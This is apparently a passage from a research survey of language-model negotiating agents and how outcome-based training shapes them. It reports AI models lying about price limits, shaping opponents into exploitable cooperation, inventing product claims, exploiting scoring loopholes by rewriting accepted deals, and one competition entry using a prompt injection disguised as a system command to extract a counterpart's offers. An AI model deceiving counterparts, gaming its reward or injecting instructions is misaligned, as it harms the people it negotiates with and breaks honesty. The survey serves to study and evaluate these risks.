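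Piche and colleagues gave an untrained model detailed tit-for-tat instructions for each game. These produced the same behavior in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games, where it is harder to tell whether a partner has cooperated.

The agents also played half their training games against older versions of themselves. In the game with hats, books and balls, runs without these older opponents ended in greedy play. Even with older opponents, every run without the added term became greedy in all three games.

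The main practical restriction is that training requires the other side's rewards, because the added term includes that side's advantage. A company that runs both agents can use the method, but rival companies training against each other would have to share their rewards or estimate each other's. After training, the agent no longer needs this information and sees only its own hand, the messages and the results of earlier rounds. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more than two agents, which requires every agent's advantage.

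### Teaching the other side to lose

Opponent shaping doesn't have to lead to cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to influence how another copy learned. Their method, ShapeLLM, updates the two copies on different schedules. The copies play five episodes of 20 rounds each, and the ordinary learner updates after every episode. The shaper updates only after all five, based on its total score, so it gets credit for early moves that change how its opponent plays later. The shaper also sees a running count of all the outcomes so far.

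In the researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two ordinary learners ended up with 1 point each. The shaper averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10. The opponent had learned to keep cooperating with a player that almost always defected, although defecting every time would have guaranteed it at least 1 point per round.

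The training curves suggest how this happened. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady, apparently to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. Giving an ordinary learner the running count didn't have this effect, so the longer schedule mattered. The final test used the two models as they were at the end of training, so it doesn't show how long an opponent would have continued to cooperate if it had kept learning.

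The same method helped both sides when the shaper's best outcome was also good for its opponent. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 points if both hunt a stag, but a player that hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare is safer but earns fewer points. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares, and the average across all pairs was 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

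Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's reward to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6, and the opponent then averaged 2.86 points instead of 0.10. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both scores, but in equilibrium the shaper would then cooperate while its opponent defected. The agents trained on the sum of scores in Trust-and-Split had the same weakness.

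These experiments used one small model, and each move was a single token, so neither side could persuade or mislead the other in words. They still show a risk for a company that keeps retraining its negotiator on recent conversations. A customer's software could teach the negotiator to concede early by accepting terms slightly better for the company each time it did so. The software would need no access to the negotiator beyond those conversations.

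### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Researchers had studied retaliation in a much larger game before they began training language models this way. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added negotiation to DeepMind agents that already played the board game Diplomacy. The agents proposed contracts about their next moves instead of using ordinary language, and simulated how the game might continue under each contract.

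When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't. The researchers then added agents that broke a contract whenever their simulations predicted a gain. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses against contract-breakers. Some agents refused to deal with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game. Others tried to reduce its chance of winning, even if that also reduced their own somewhat. The second defense worked better, and when most players used it, contract-breakers won less often than the players who punished them.

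Finally, the researchers tuned an agent to choose the best moment to break a contract against six players that would punish it for doing so. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and broke them only late in the game, when the gain was large and the others were too weak to respond. It won only 1% to 2% more often than the other players did.

In this study, the researchers froze the underlying policies and wrote the rules for breaking contracts and punishing those who broke them, so it doesn't show that agents would learn to punish by themselves. Punishing also lowers the punisher's own reward, and the researchers found that agents might gain by leaving it to others, so agents that punish might stop if they kept learning.

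### Deals between strangers

In a one-off deal, neither side can reward or punish the other later. Duque and colleagues point out that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does. An agent trained to reciprocate is at a disadvantage here because it starts by cooperating. In the ten-round version, it lost only the first round to a player that always defected, but strangers making a one-off deal play only that round.

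A single negotiation has several turns, so an agent could in principle reciprocate concessions within it, but the Advantage Alignment formula requires payoffs along the way. If the only score comes at the end, every turn gets the same advantage. Suppose the talks fail, with both sides at an advantage of -0.5. On the fifth turn, the agent's four earlier advantages add up to -2, so with β at 1 and no discounting, the added term is -2 times the other side's -0.5, or 1. This outweighs the agent's own -0.5, so the update would make the behavior that led to failure more likely. To use the formula within a negotiation, a developer would need a reliable estimate of how each turn changed both sides' prospects.

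The splitting games also leave out a central part of bargaining, the need to agree. If both sides claim everything, the program still gives each of them half. In an ordinary negotiation, two agents that refused to give way would get nothing, as happened in most negotiations between Chawla and colleagues' stubborn models. Because the other side can refuse, a greedy agent has some reason to compromise even with a stranger. If they are haggling over a single price, greed also doesn't reduce their combined gain as long as they reach a deal.

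Strangers can still face consequences if someone else keeps a record or enforces the deal. Kramár and colleagues mention two ways people do this, reputation systems and courts. Seller ratings, for example, turn a series of one-off deals into something closer to a repeated game. Binding contracts protect against broken promises but not bad terms. Neither Trust-and-Split nor the ShapeLLM games include ratings or enforcement, so these experiments can't show whether agents trained with either would learn to treat strangers well.

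## Deception, harm to the other side and loopholes in the score

A seller that never meets the same buyer twice can raise its score at the buyer's expense. Suppose a seller will take $60 for a used printer and a buyer will pay up to $100. The seller could falsely claim to have another offer of $95 and sell for $98. This misleads the buyer, who is still $2 better off than without a deal. The seller could instead get a careless buyer to pay $120 without saying anything false, which leaves the buyer $20 worse off. Or it could discover that the scoring program records the last price the seller types, and enter $99 after the buyer has agreed to $80. A reward based only on the seller's profit would reinforce all three tactics. A rule against false claims would not prevent the $120 sale, and checking that the price is within the buyer's limit would not catch the invented offer or the altered price.

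### Bargaining over groceries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied both honesty and profit by having language models bargain over ten grocery items, such as rice. The buyer's reservation price is what the buyer would pay for the item on the open market, and the seller's is what the seller would receive for it there. The buyer's is always higher, so every failed negotiation loses the surplus a deal would have created.

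In each round, the two sides submit a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. For example, a buyer offering $2.40 and a seller asking $2.20 would trade at $2.30.

The researchers used four information conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from, which was $1.20 to $2.10 for a seller of rice.

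Except when both sides knew everything, GPT-5.2 then judged the negotiation. It saw the messages, the offers and both true limits, and rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4:

- 0: lies outright about its own limit
- 1: makes misleading claims that are technically true
- 2: says nothing false or misleading, but keeps back information that would hurt its position
- 3: is fairly open about its limit while still pursuing its own interest
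- 4: helps the other side even against its own interest

A similar scale measured credulity. A side scored 0 if it ignored or questioned everything it heard, and 4 if it trusted the other side even to its own detriment. The researchers treated 2 as neutral on both scales.

They first tested five existing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, with each model playing both sides. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty was between 1.0 and 1.3. In one sale of bread, where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, although its limit was $1.32. The buyer paid $2.30, and the judge gave the seller 0 for honesty.

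This dishonesty didn't lead to better deals overall. Game theory predicts that a side with more information should get most of the surplus, but the side that knew both limits got only 28% to 42% of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the better-informed side conceded to extreme opening offers from the other. In one passage they instead attribute the uneven prices to the credulity of uninformed agents, but those agents got the larger share.

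### What training for profit changed

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning turned off to save computation. They trained one model as a buyer and another as a seller, each in the condition where only the trained side knew both limits. Each model negotiated against a frozen, untrained copy and received its share of the surplus as the reward, or zero if there was no deal. The table compares each trained model with the untrained one on the same scenarios, in the condition used for training. Prices and gains are percentages of the surplus.

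| Trained side | Price in completed deals | Trained side's gain | Its honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | -45.4 | +34.1 | -0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | -45.9 | +37.4 | -0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +34.5 | +31.3 | -0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +47.2 | +18.4 | -0.72 |

Every trained model got better prices and a lower honesty rating. The CISPO seller raised prices the most but gained the least, because its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

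The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price. Buyers that had gained 63% of the surplus from the untrained seller now lost about 3%, so they would have done better to buy on the open market. A buyer can only lose by offering more than its reservation price, because the final price is never higher than the buyer's offer. The environment allowed such offers, and the reward encouraged the seller to seek them. In one sale of salt, the seller's reservation price was $4.52 and the buyer's was $6.17, but they traded at $6.50. The reward formula gives the seller 1.98 / 1.65, or 120% of the surplus.

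The average doesn't show how many buyers overpaid. Some buyers and sellers had limits only a few cents apart, and in those cases a small overpayment is a large percentage of the surplus. The published figures for the CISPO seller are also inconsistent. The changes in the two sides' gains should add up to the change in the deal rate, which was -28 points, but they add up to -48. The buyers clearly did much worse, but the size of their loss is uncertain.

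Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to negotiate against itself as both buyer and seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, training shifted the prices that two copies of the model agreed on toward the seller by 15% of the surplus with GRPO and 22% with CISPO. The seller's honesty rating fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's didn't change measurably with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

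The copies also closed fewer deals. According to the paper's main text, joint self-play reduced the total gain by up to 14% of the surplus, but in the appendix that figure is for the jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer. The largest loss reported there for two trained copies is 8%. In one condition with CISPO, the seller gained 15% of the surplus and the buyer lost 22%, so training mostly moved money from the buyer to the seller, and the remaining 7% went to neither.

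### Dishonest words or aggressive prices

Miceli-Barone and colleagues show that training lowered the honesty ratings, since their comparisons used the same scenarios and the same starting model. But the five existing models already scored far below neutral, so the training at most strengthened a tendency that language models have without it. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that deception emerges from maximising profit alone.

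It is also unclear how much of the lower rating reflects what the models said, since training changed their prices far more than their wording. In the salt example, the untrained seller asked for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00, but both wrote that they wanted a fair price and neither mentioned its limit. The judge was probably reacting to the prices when it gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0, the score meant for an outright lie about a seller's limit.

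The judge could reasonably count prices, since a seller that knows a buyer's limit and calls a price above it fair is misleading the buyer. But in the salt example neither side knew the other's limit. Researchers could separate the effect of prices from that of wording by having the judge rate the messages with the prices removed, and by checking its ratings against people's. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report neither test, but they do report that the untrained seller's rating fell by about 0.1 in some conditions when it faced a trained buyer, so the rating also depends on the counterpart.

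The lower ratings did not always come with higher profits. The trained sellers' honesty fell furthest when neither side knew the other's limit, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO. In that condition, their gains fell by 10% of the surplus with GRPO and 28% with CISPO, because they lost so many deals. They seem to have carried an aggressive style from the condition they trained in to one where it didn't work.

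The researchers also plot honesty against profit for the five existing models, whose profits were almost identical. This comparison can't show whether honest models bargain less well, because each model was negotiating with itself. The average profit of the two sides is therefore half the deal rate, no matter how well either side bargained.

The grocery experiment trained only one small model, in negotiations over cheap groceries. Other experiments show that outcome rewards don't always make models less truthful. When Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on its highest-scoring games, its share of false or inconsistent messages fell. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split usually told the truth because lying gained them nothing. The grocery experiment is good evidence that training for profit can lead to prices that hurt a weak counterpart, but it only suggests that such training teaches a model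 to lie.

### Lying, bluffing and keeping quiet

A single honesty score also combines behavior that people judge very differently. Suppose the seller with the $60 limit knows that its printer has a worn part. The scores below apply the grocery experiment's scale to things this seller might do.

| What the seller does | Type of behavior | Honesty score | What a checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
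| Says the part is new | Lie about the product | Not covered | The printer's condition |
| Says it can't take less than $90 | Bluff about its limit | 0 | The seller's limit |
| Asks $110 and gives no reason | High offer | 2 | Nothing |
| Doesn't reveal its $60 limit | Silence about its limit | 2 | Nothing |
| Doesn't mention the worn part | Silence about a defect | Not covered | The printer's condition and what the buyer has heard |

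A bluff about a limit is a false statement, so the scale counts it as a lie. But many negotiators expect such bluffs and give them little weight, whereas a buyer who is told that a part is new may rely on that claim. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the cologne buyer bluffed about its limit when it said it could go no higher than $30.

Whether a seller's silence is lawful depends on the jurisdiction and on what the seller has to disclose. People also disagree about whether it is deceptive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions of deception from philosophy. Some require an intention to create a false belief, while others include leaving someone with a false belief by omission.

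A model can keep its limit private without saying anything false, and if it had to reveal the limit, the other side could demand nearly all the surplus. A developer could therefore penalize false statements about the product and failure to disclose serious defects, without penalizing silence about the limit. Whether to allow bluffs is a separate choice, and a strict rule against them may reduce the model's gains.

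### Pitches that win customers and votes

A model haggling over salt in a simulator has little to lie about except its limit. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a setting with more scope for false claims, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between two pitches for the same product. Each pitch was a single message, with no haggling.

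El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for 1,024 new products against the original descriptions and counted how many misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | After |
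|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the model trained with text feedback wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. The models invented such details even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. El and Zou point out that such claims could be unlawful under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices.

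Misrepresentation rose in all four cases but stayed rare, and the largest increase did not coincide with the largest gain in sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half with almost no gain in sales. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised Llama's misrepresentation rate by only 5.7%. Their summary of the election experiment similarly pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language.

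In that experiment, the two models wrote campaign messages for real candidates. After training, they won 52.4% to 54.9% of the simulated votes against their untrained versions, and the share of messages with disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. In a third experiment, on social media posts, training with text feedback made both models' posts more popular. It raised Qwen's disinformation rate from 1.7% to 4.8% but lowered Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%.

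Further tests supported some of the findings more than others. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the rate among simulated customers. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of personality, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average.

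The experiments give reason for concern about rewarding persuasion, but the effect varies too much between models and tasks to predict how a model trained to negotiate would behave. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so the model faced no penalty for a false claim about silicone. Real users, as El and Zou acknowledge, can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated claims. Training also raised the rate of invented facts in the car-sales calls that Wang and colleagues simulated.

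### Points from errors in the environment

A model can also gain points without persuading anyone if the program that runs the negotiation has a flaw, such as those below.

| Flaw | How it can raise the score | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A practice seller agrees to sell below its cost | The buyer gets more than the whole surplus | Reject replies below the seller's cost |
| A practice buyer offers more than its limit | The seller gets more than the whole surplus | Reject offers above the buyer's limit |
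| A model can add terms when it accepts an offer | It closes on terms the other side never agreed to | Ignore terms attached to an acceptance |
| A missing contract term scores better than a bad one | The model gains by leaving the term out | Require every term, or give a missing one its lowest value |
| A program reads a price in a message as a deal | The model scores for a question or a remark | Count only formal offers |
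| A message promises extras that the score ignores | The buyer pays more, but the seller bears no cost | Record the promise and subtract its cost |

Some environments already include these fixes. Liu and colleagues block sales below the practice seller's cost, and Bergemann and colleagues count only formal offers.

The clearest sign of a model learning to use a loophole comes from Tabacof and Joglekar's contract negotiations. In training, if a seller attached any terms to its acceptance, their program applied those terms and then closed the deal. If a buyer offered $40,000 for a car, the seller could accept but enter $42,500, and the deal would close at the higher price. In 2017, Yarats and Lewis had found models attempting a similar trick in words.

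The testing program ignored these additions but recorded how often sellers tried them. Untrained sellers and those trained at the standard learning rate did so in at most 5% of their final acceptances. For the smallest seller trained at ten times that rate, the figure was 56%. This is consistent with a model that had learned to rewrite deals, but some of the added terms may have been errors, because the same seller was malfunctioning in other ways. Fragments of its code appeared in 91.6% of its messages, and it sometimes sent unfilled placeholders such as "[mention your specialty]".

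The flaw with missing terms arises because the program gives zero points for a term that nobody names, even though the worst version of that term can be worth less than zero. Suppose a seller loses 10 points for next-day delivery and gains 10 for delivery in a month. The seller can avoid the loss by never mentioning delivery, though in practice the customer would still need a delivery date.

Misnamed terms create a similar loophole. The buyer sees the promise in the contract, but the program treats the term as missing, so the seller can make a concession without lowering its own score. Tabacof and Joglekar found that 4% to 6% of the terms named by every seller, trained or untrained, had unrecognized names, so there is little sign that training taught sellers to do this. Rejecting unrecognized names and asking the model to try again would close the loophole.

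### What safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to be honest. *AI-LieDar (2024)* tested this in 60 scenarios where telling the truth conflicted with a model's goal, and found that models could still lie when steered towards truthfulness. El and Zou's models also invented claims despite instructions to be truthful. In AI-LieDar, removing the reason to lie from a scenario raised the truthfulness rate by about 40%, but this is hard to do in a negotiation because the reward itself can give the model a reason to lie.

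A developer can instead make honesty part of the reward. Suppose bluffing about its limit raises a seller's average share of the surplus from 55% to 60%. If the program caught every bluff, a penalty above 0.05 would make bluffing lower the seller's average reward. If it caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be above 0.10. Either way, the seller gives up the extra 5 percentage points when it stops bluffing. Training with a penalty also favors bluffs that the program misses.

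Abdulhai and colleagues trained models with a penalty for deception. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares what a listener believes after each message with the facts. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house with five features. If the house is small but the seller calls it spacious, the buyer's belief moves away from the truth and the seller's deception score rises. The measure also catches messages that are misleading but not strictly false. It agreed with human judgments of deception more closely than the other measures the researchers tested.

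The trained models were 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. This figure doesn't measure how many visits or sales the seller lost. If the deception measure were applied to price limits, it could also penalize a seller for legitimately staying silent, because a buyer that overestimates the seller's limit will keep doing so until the seller reveals it. A developer would probably want to use the measure only for facts about the product.

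*Can LLMs Lie? (2025)* measures the tradeoff between honesty and sales more directly. In its test, a sales agent talks to a fixed buyer for three rounds about a product with known strengths and weaknesses. The researchers steered the agent's internal activity towards honesty as it wrote, instead of training it on sales results. The steered agent was more honest and sold less, but it sold more than agents that reached the same level of honesty through personality instructions alone. Steering towards dishonesty gave the most dishonest agents higher sales.

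A program could also check each claim against private facts before sending the message. In the bread sale, it would only have to compare the claimed minimum of $2.30 with the real limit of $1.32. Other claims are harder to check. The seller also said that $1.50 barely covered its flour and time, but the scenario gave only the price at which it could sell elsewhere, not the cost of baking. A company could more easily check claims about its products, using its own records. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call for honesty constraints and training against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators, but they didn't test either, so it is unknown how much surplus their buyers and sellers would lose.

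Protecting the counterpart's limit seems to reduce an agent's gains less, because it rules out only deals that would leave the other side worse off. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer with this protection, and it still won 84% of the surplus in its completed deals on new products. They didn't train a second buyer without the protection, so the exact reduction is unknown. In the salt sale, holding the price to the buyer's limit would have cut the seller's profit from $1.98 to $1.65.

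Outside a simulator, a company that deploys a seller normally doesn't know what its customers can afford, and a seller with that information could use it to charge more. The check is safer in the buyer's own software, which could block any offer above the buyer's limit without revealing that limit to the seller.

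## Testing whether the skill carries over

A trained negotiator also needs to be tested on products and counterparts it did not encounter in training. The result can depend on the measure used. An agent that accepts every offer has a perfect deal rate, even if the terms are bad. The average result in completed deals can make an overly demanding agent look good, because it leaves out the negotiations that failed because the agent asked for too much.

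### Two agents, six measures

Suppose an accommodating agent and a stubborn agent each negotiate service contracts with other parties, and a contract is worth up to 100 points to each side. The accommodating agent reaches a deal in 96% of its negotiations, and its average deal gives it 45 points and its counterpart 70. The stubborn agent reaches a deal in 70%, and its average deal gives it 64 points and its counterpart 40.

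| Measure | Accommodating agent | Stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 96% | 70% |
| Own points per completed deal | 45 | 64 |
| Own points per negotiation, if no deal scores 0 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Own points per negotiation, if no deal scores -30 | 42.0 | 35.8 |
| Counterpart's points per negotiation, if no deal scores 0 | 67.2 | 28.0 |
| Both sides' points per negotiation, if no deal scores 0 | 110.4 | 72.8 |

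The stubborn agent scores far more points per deal, but it is only slightly ahead when failed negotiations count as zero. If an agent's owner loses more than about 6 points from each failure, the accommodating agent is the better choice. Publishing the deal rate and the points per deal separately lets readers work this out for their own situation.

The stubborn agent's deals are also worth less in total, 104 points against 115, so it gets a larger share of a smaller total. When a negotiation covers several issues, a low total suggests that the agent is missing good swaps.

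Average results per completed deal can also mislead because a seller can raise its average by failing to close the harder deals. Suppose half of all buyers would give any seller 60 points, and the other half would give at most 30. A seller that gets these amounts from every buyer averages 45 points per deal. One that closes only with the flexible buyers averages 60, although it got no more from any of them. Testers can avoid this error by comparing two agents only on scenarios that both closed and reporting failures separately.

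### 1,152 matched negotiations

Tabacof and Joglekar, of Fin AI Research, designed their test around these problems. They trained four sizes of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to sell in eight kinds of business negotiation. In each contract, the two sides want opposite things on three to five terms, such as the price. For the other terms, the program picks each side's preferred option separately at random, so the two may agree or differ. It also picks at random how much each side cares about each term, which creates room for logrolling.

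In one test negotiation over a used car, the buyer offered $40,000 for a sedan with the premium interior. The seller would accept that price if the deal included an annual service plan and accessories. The buyer agreed to the service plan but not the accessories, and the seller accepted. They settled five of the contract's ten terms and never mentioned the other five.

The researchers trained the sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two new buyers: GPT-5.6-Terra, from the same model family as the training buyers, and Claude Sonnet 5, from a different one. The test also included the used-car sale, which the researchers had kept out of training.

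Tabacof and Joglekar drew 64 sets of private preferences for each of the nine kinds of negotiation and used each set with both buyers, for a total of 1,152 negotiations per seller. Every seller faced the same 1,152, so the researchers could subtract the untrained model's result from the trained model's on each one, which removes the luck of drawing easy scenarios. The scenarios came from 64 random seeds, each shared by 18 negotiations. The researchers treated each group of 18 as one unit when they calculated margins of error, because treating related negotiations as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

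Before running the test, the researchers chose their four main comparisons and a list of warning signs, including a deal rate that falls while the seller's terms improve and negotiations that run until the time limit. They logged every later departure from the plan.

According to that log, an early version of the testing program deleted the seller's sentences before the buyer saw them and allowed the seller only half as many rounds as in training. Correcting these and other errors changed some sellers' average scores by up to 0.4, about five times the largest gain from training at the standard settings. The researchers discarded all results from the faulty version.

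### Model size and learning rate

The score is the contract's value to the seller on a scale from 0 to 1, or -0.3 if there is no deal. The table shows each model's score before training and after training at two learning rates, which control how far each update moves the model's parameters. Tabacof and Joglekar first trained every model size at the same rate, then repeated the training at three times that rate. Gains are relative to the score before training.

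| Model size | Before training | Shared rate, 104 steps | Gain | Tripled rate, 56 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 | +0.080 |

At the shared rate, the gain grew with model size, and the smallest model, at 2.3B, gained nothing measurable. In comparisons after 56 to 64 steps, the tripled rate beat the shared rate at every size, by 0.032 for the 2.3B model and 0.081 for the 4.5B model. The 2.3B model's result at the shared rate therefore doesn't show that a model of that size can't learn to negotiate. After 104 steps at the shared rate, the two larger models had roughly caught up with their counterparts at the tripled rate, but the two smaller ones had not.

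The 2.3B seller's score stayed flat at the shared rate, but the way it bargained changed. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, while the average value of its deals rose from 0.469 to 0.496. These effects cancel out when a failed negotiation scores -0.3. If failures had scored zero, its score would have risen by about 0.01.

Choosing a larger model helped at least as much as training a small one. The untrained 12B model scored 0.525, slightly more than the best 4.5B seller. The 12B seller trained at the tripled rate beat Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) as sellers, but the 12B model had matched both before any training.

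The experiment can't establish how the benefit of training depends on model size. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, and a second run might have come out differently. The two smaller models have a different internal design from the two larger ones. At the shared rate, about half of the growth in the gain comes between 4.5B and 12B, where the design changes. The larger models also used more computation per step. The researchers acknowledge all of this and don't fit a formula relating gain to size.

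### Where the extra points came from

The two 31B sellers have almost the same score, but the one trained at the shared rate hurt buyers more. In scenarios where both the trained and the untrained model reached a deal, that seller lowered the buyer's score by 0.072 on the same 0-to-1 scale. The seller trained at the tripled rate lowered it by 0.039, and the two sides' combined score rose by 0.042.

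For both larger models, at both rates, 75% to 81% of the seller's gain came from terms on which the two sides want opposite things. Training therefore taught these models more about claiming value than about finding good swaps. The two smaller models seem to have gained more from the other terms, but the difference between the two kinds of terms was clear in only one of the four cases.

The larger sellers also learned to start with detailed demands. Before training, the 31B model named at least one contract term in its first message in 26.0% of negotiations. After training at the tripled rate, it did so in 99.7%, naming about six terms on average. The seller would have scored 0.757 if buyers had accepted these openings unchanged, but its actual score was 0.135 lower.

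This pattern fits the anchoring seen in price negotiations, but ambitious openings can't be the whole explanation, because the 4.5B seller, which gained the most, named terms at the start only 20.7% of the time. Tabacof and Joglekar note that they did not test a scripted seller that makes one fixed offer and waits. If such a script scored nearly as well as the trained models, most of the models' apparent skill would come from their choice of opening offer.

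### A gain against only one buyer

The researchers trained one more 2.3B seller, at ten times the shared rate. It scored 0.473 overall, higher than the 2.3B seller trained at the tripled rate. Compared with the untrained model, it scored 0.112 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.012 lower against Claude Sonnet 5, a drop too small to distinguish from no change.

Terra comes from the same family as the practice buyers, so the seller had probably learned a tactic that works on those particular models. With only one test buyer from each family, the experiment can't show whether the cause was the family or some other difference between the two models. Still, a developer should test against more than one unfamiliar model, because this seller would have looked like the most successful of the small ones in a test against Terra alone. A test can miss the gap between practice and deployment that Wang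 and colleagues describe if the test counterpart resembles the practice one.

The transcripts also showed problems with this seller, which often added terms when it accepted an offer and left fragments of code in its messages. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", compared with 16.1% before training. In negotiations that failed, it repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns. The deal rate fell from 93.9% to 87.6%.

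The usual measure of drift from the original model would not have identified it. The 31B seller trained at the tripled rate had drifted further (0.437, compared with 0.313) but closed every deal and did equally well against both buyers.

### A product outside the training set

The used-car sale is the test's only evidence about an unfamiliar kind of contract. The 31B seller gained 0.008 there at the shared rate and 0.006 at the tripled rate, compared with about 0.08 over all nine kinds of negotiation. Tabacof and Joglekar caution that each seller had only 128 car negotiations, too few to rule out a small gain. They had planned to double that number if the result was unclear, but decided against it because of the cost.

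The same figures are more informative about whether there was a large gain. For the 31B seller at the shared rate, the margin of error extends up to 0.037, less than half its overall gain, which is fairly good evidence that most of what the seller learned did not carry over to cars. One possible reason is that it had less to learn on cars, since the untrained 31B model already scored 0.638 there and only 0.542 overall. Results for the other sizes vary, and only two of the eight sellers trained at the shared or tripled rate had a gain on cars clearly above zero.

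Some sellers also seemed confused about their role. A rough automatic check flagged opening messages in the car negotiations that sounded as if the buyer had written them. It flagged 14% of the openings from the 31B seller trained at the shared rate, and all 128 openings from the 2.3B seller trained at the tripled rate. That 2.3B seller also had the largest gain on cars, 0.059, so a score computed from the contract terms can rise even when the messages would confuse a real customer.

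### Warm and ruthless agents in a competition

Larger and more varied tests exist for agents that follow written instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came from the prompts. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the press release for the final version reports over 180,000 (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

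GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each prompt emphasized warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warmer agents reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall, though they earned fewer points than colder agents in the deals they completed. When prompts emphasized dominance, agents earned more points in completed deals, but the two sides earned fewer in total.

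The press release's conclusion that warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones is true only if failed negotiations count. The preprint reports the gain in points for the lease and the job but not for the chair. The competition also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. And because the standard instructions reminded every agent that it could walk away, ruthlessness may have hurt an agent's results more than it would against a counterpart without that reminder.

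The prompt for one entry, "The Art of the Deal", told the agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both reaching agreements and claiming points, which suggests that an agent can combine friendly language with firm demands.

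Another entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means placing text in a message that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction. It sent a message that looked like a system command, telling the other agent to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. Inject+Voss then complained about any offer worse than those the other agent had revealed. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of the field.

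A reward based only on an agent's own points would favor this trick whenever it worked on the practice counterpart. The resulting score would be a poor measure of bargaining skill, and the trick would be useless against a person who could read the message. The trick did not win the competition because the organizers also scored the total value of the deal and the counterpart's experience. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, limits and options before each negotiation. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

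### Trading real belongings

Agents in these tests negotiate for fictional owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones, 69 company employees who let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then bargained in a chat channel without consulting anyone. In the market whose results were binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

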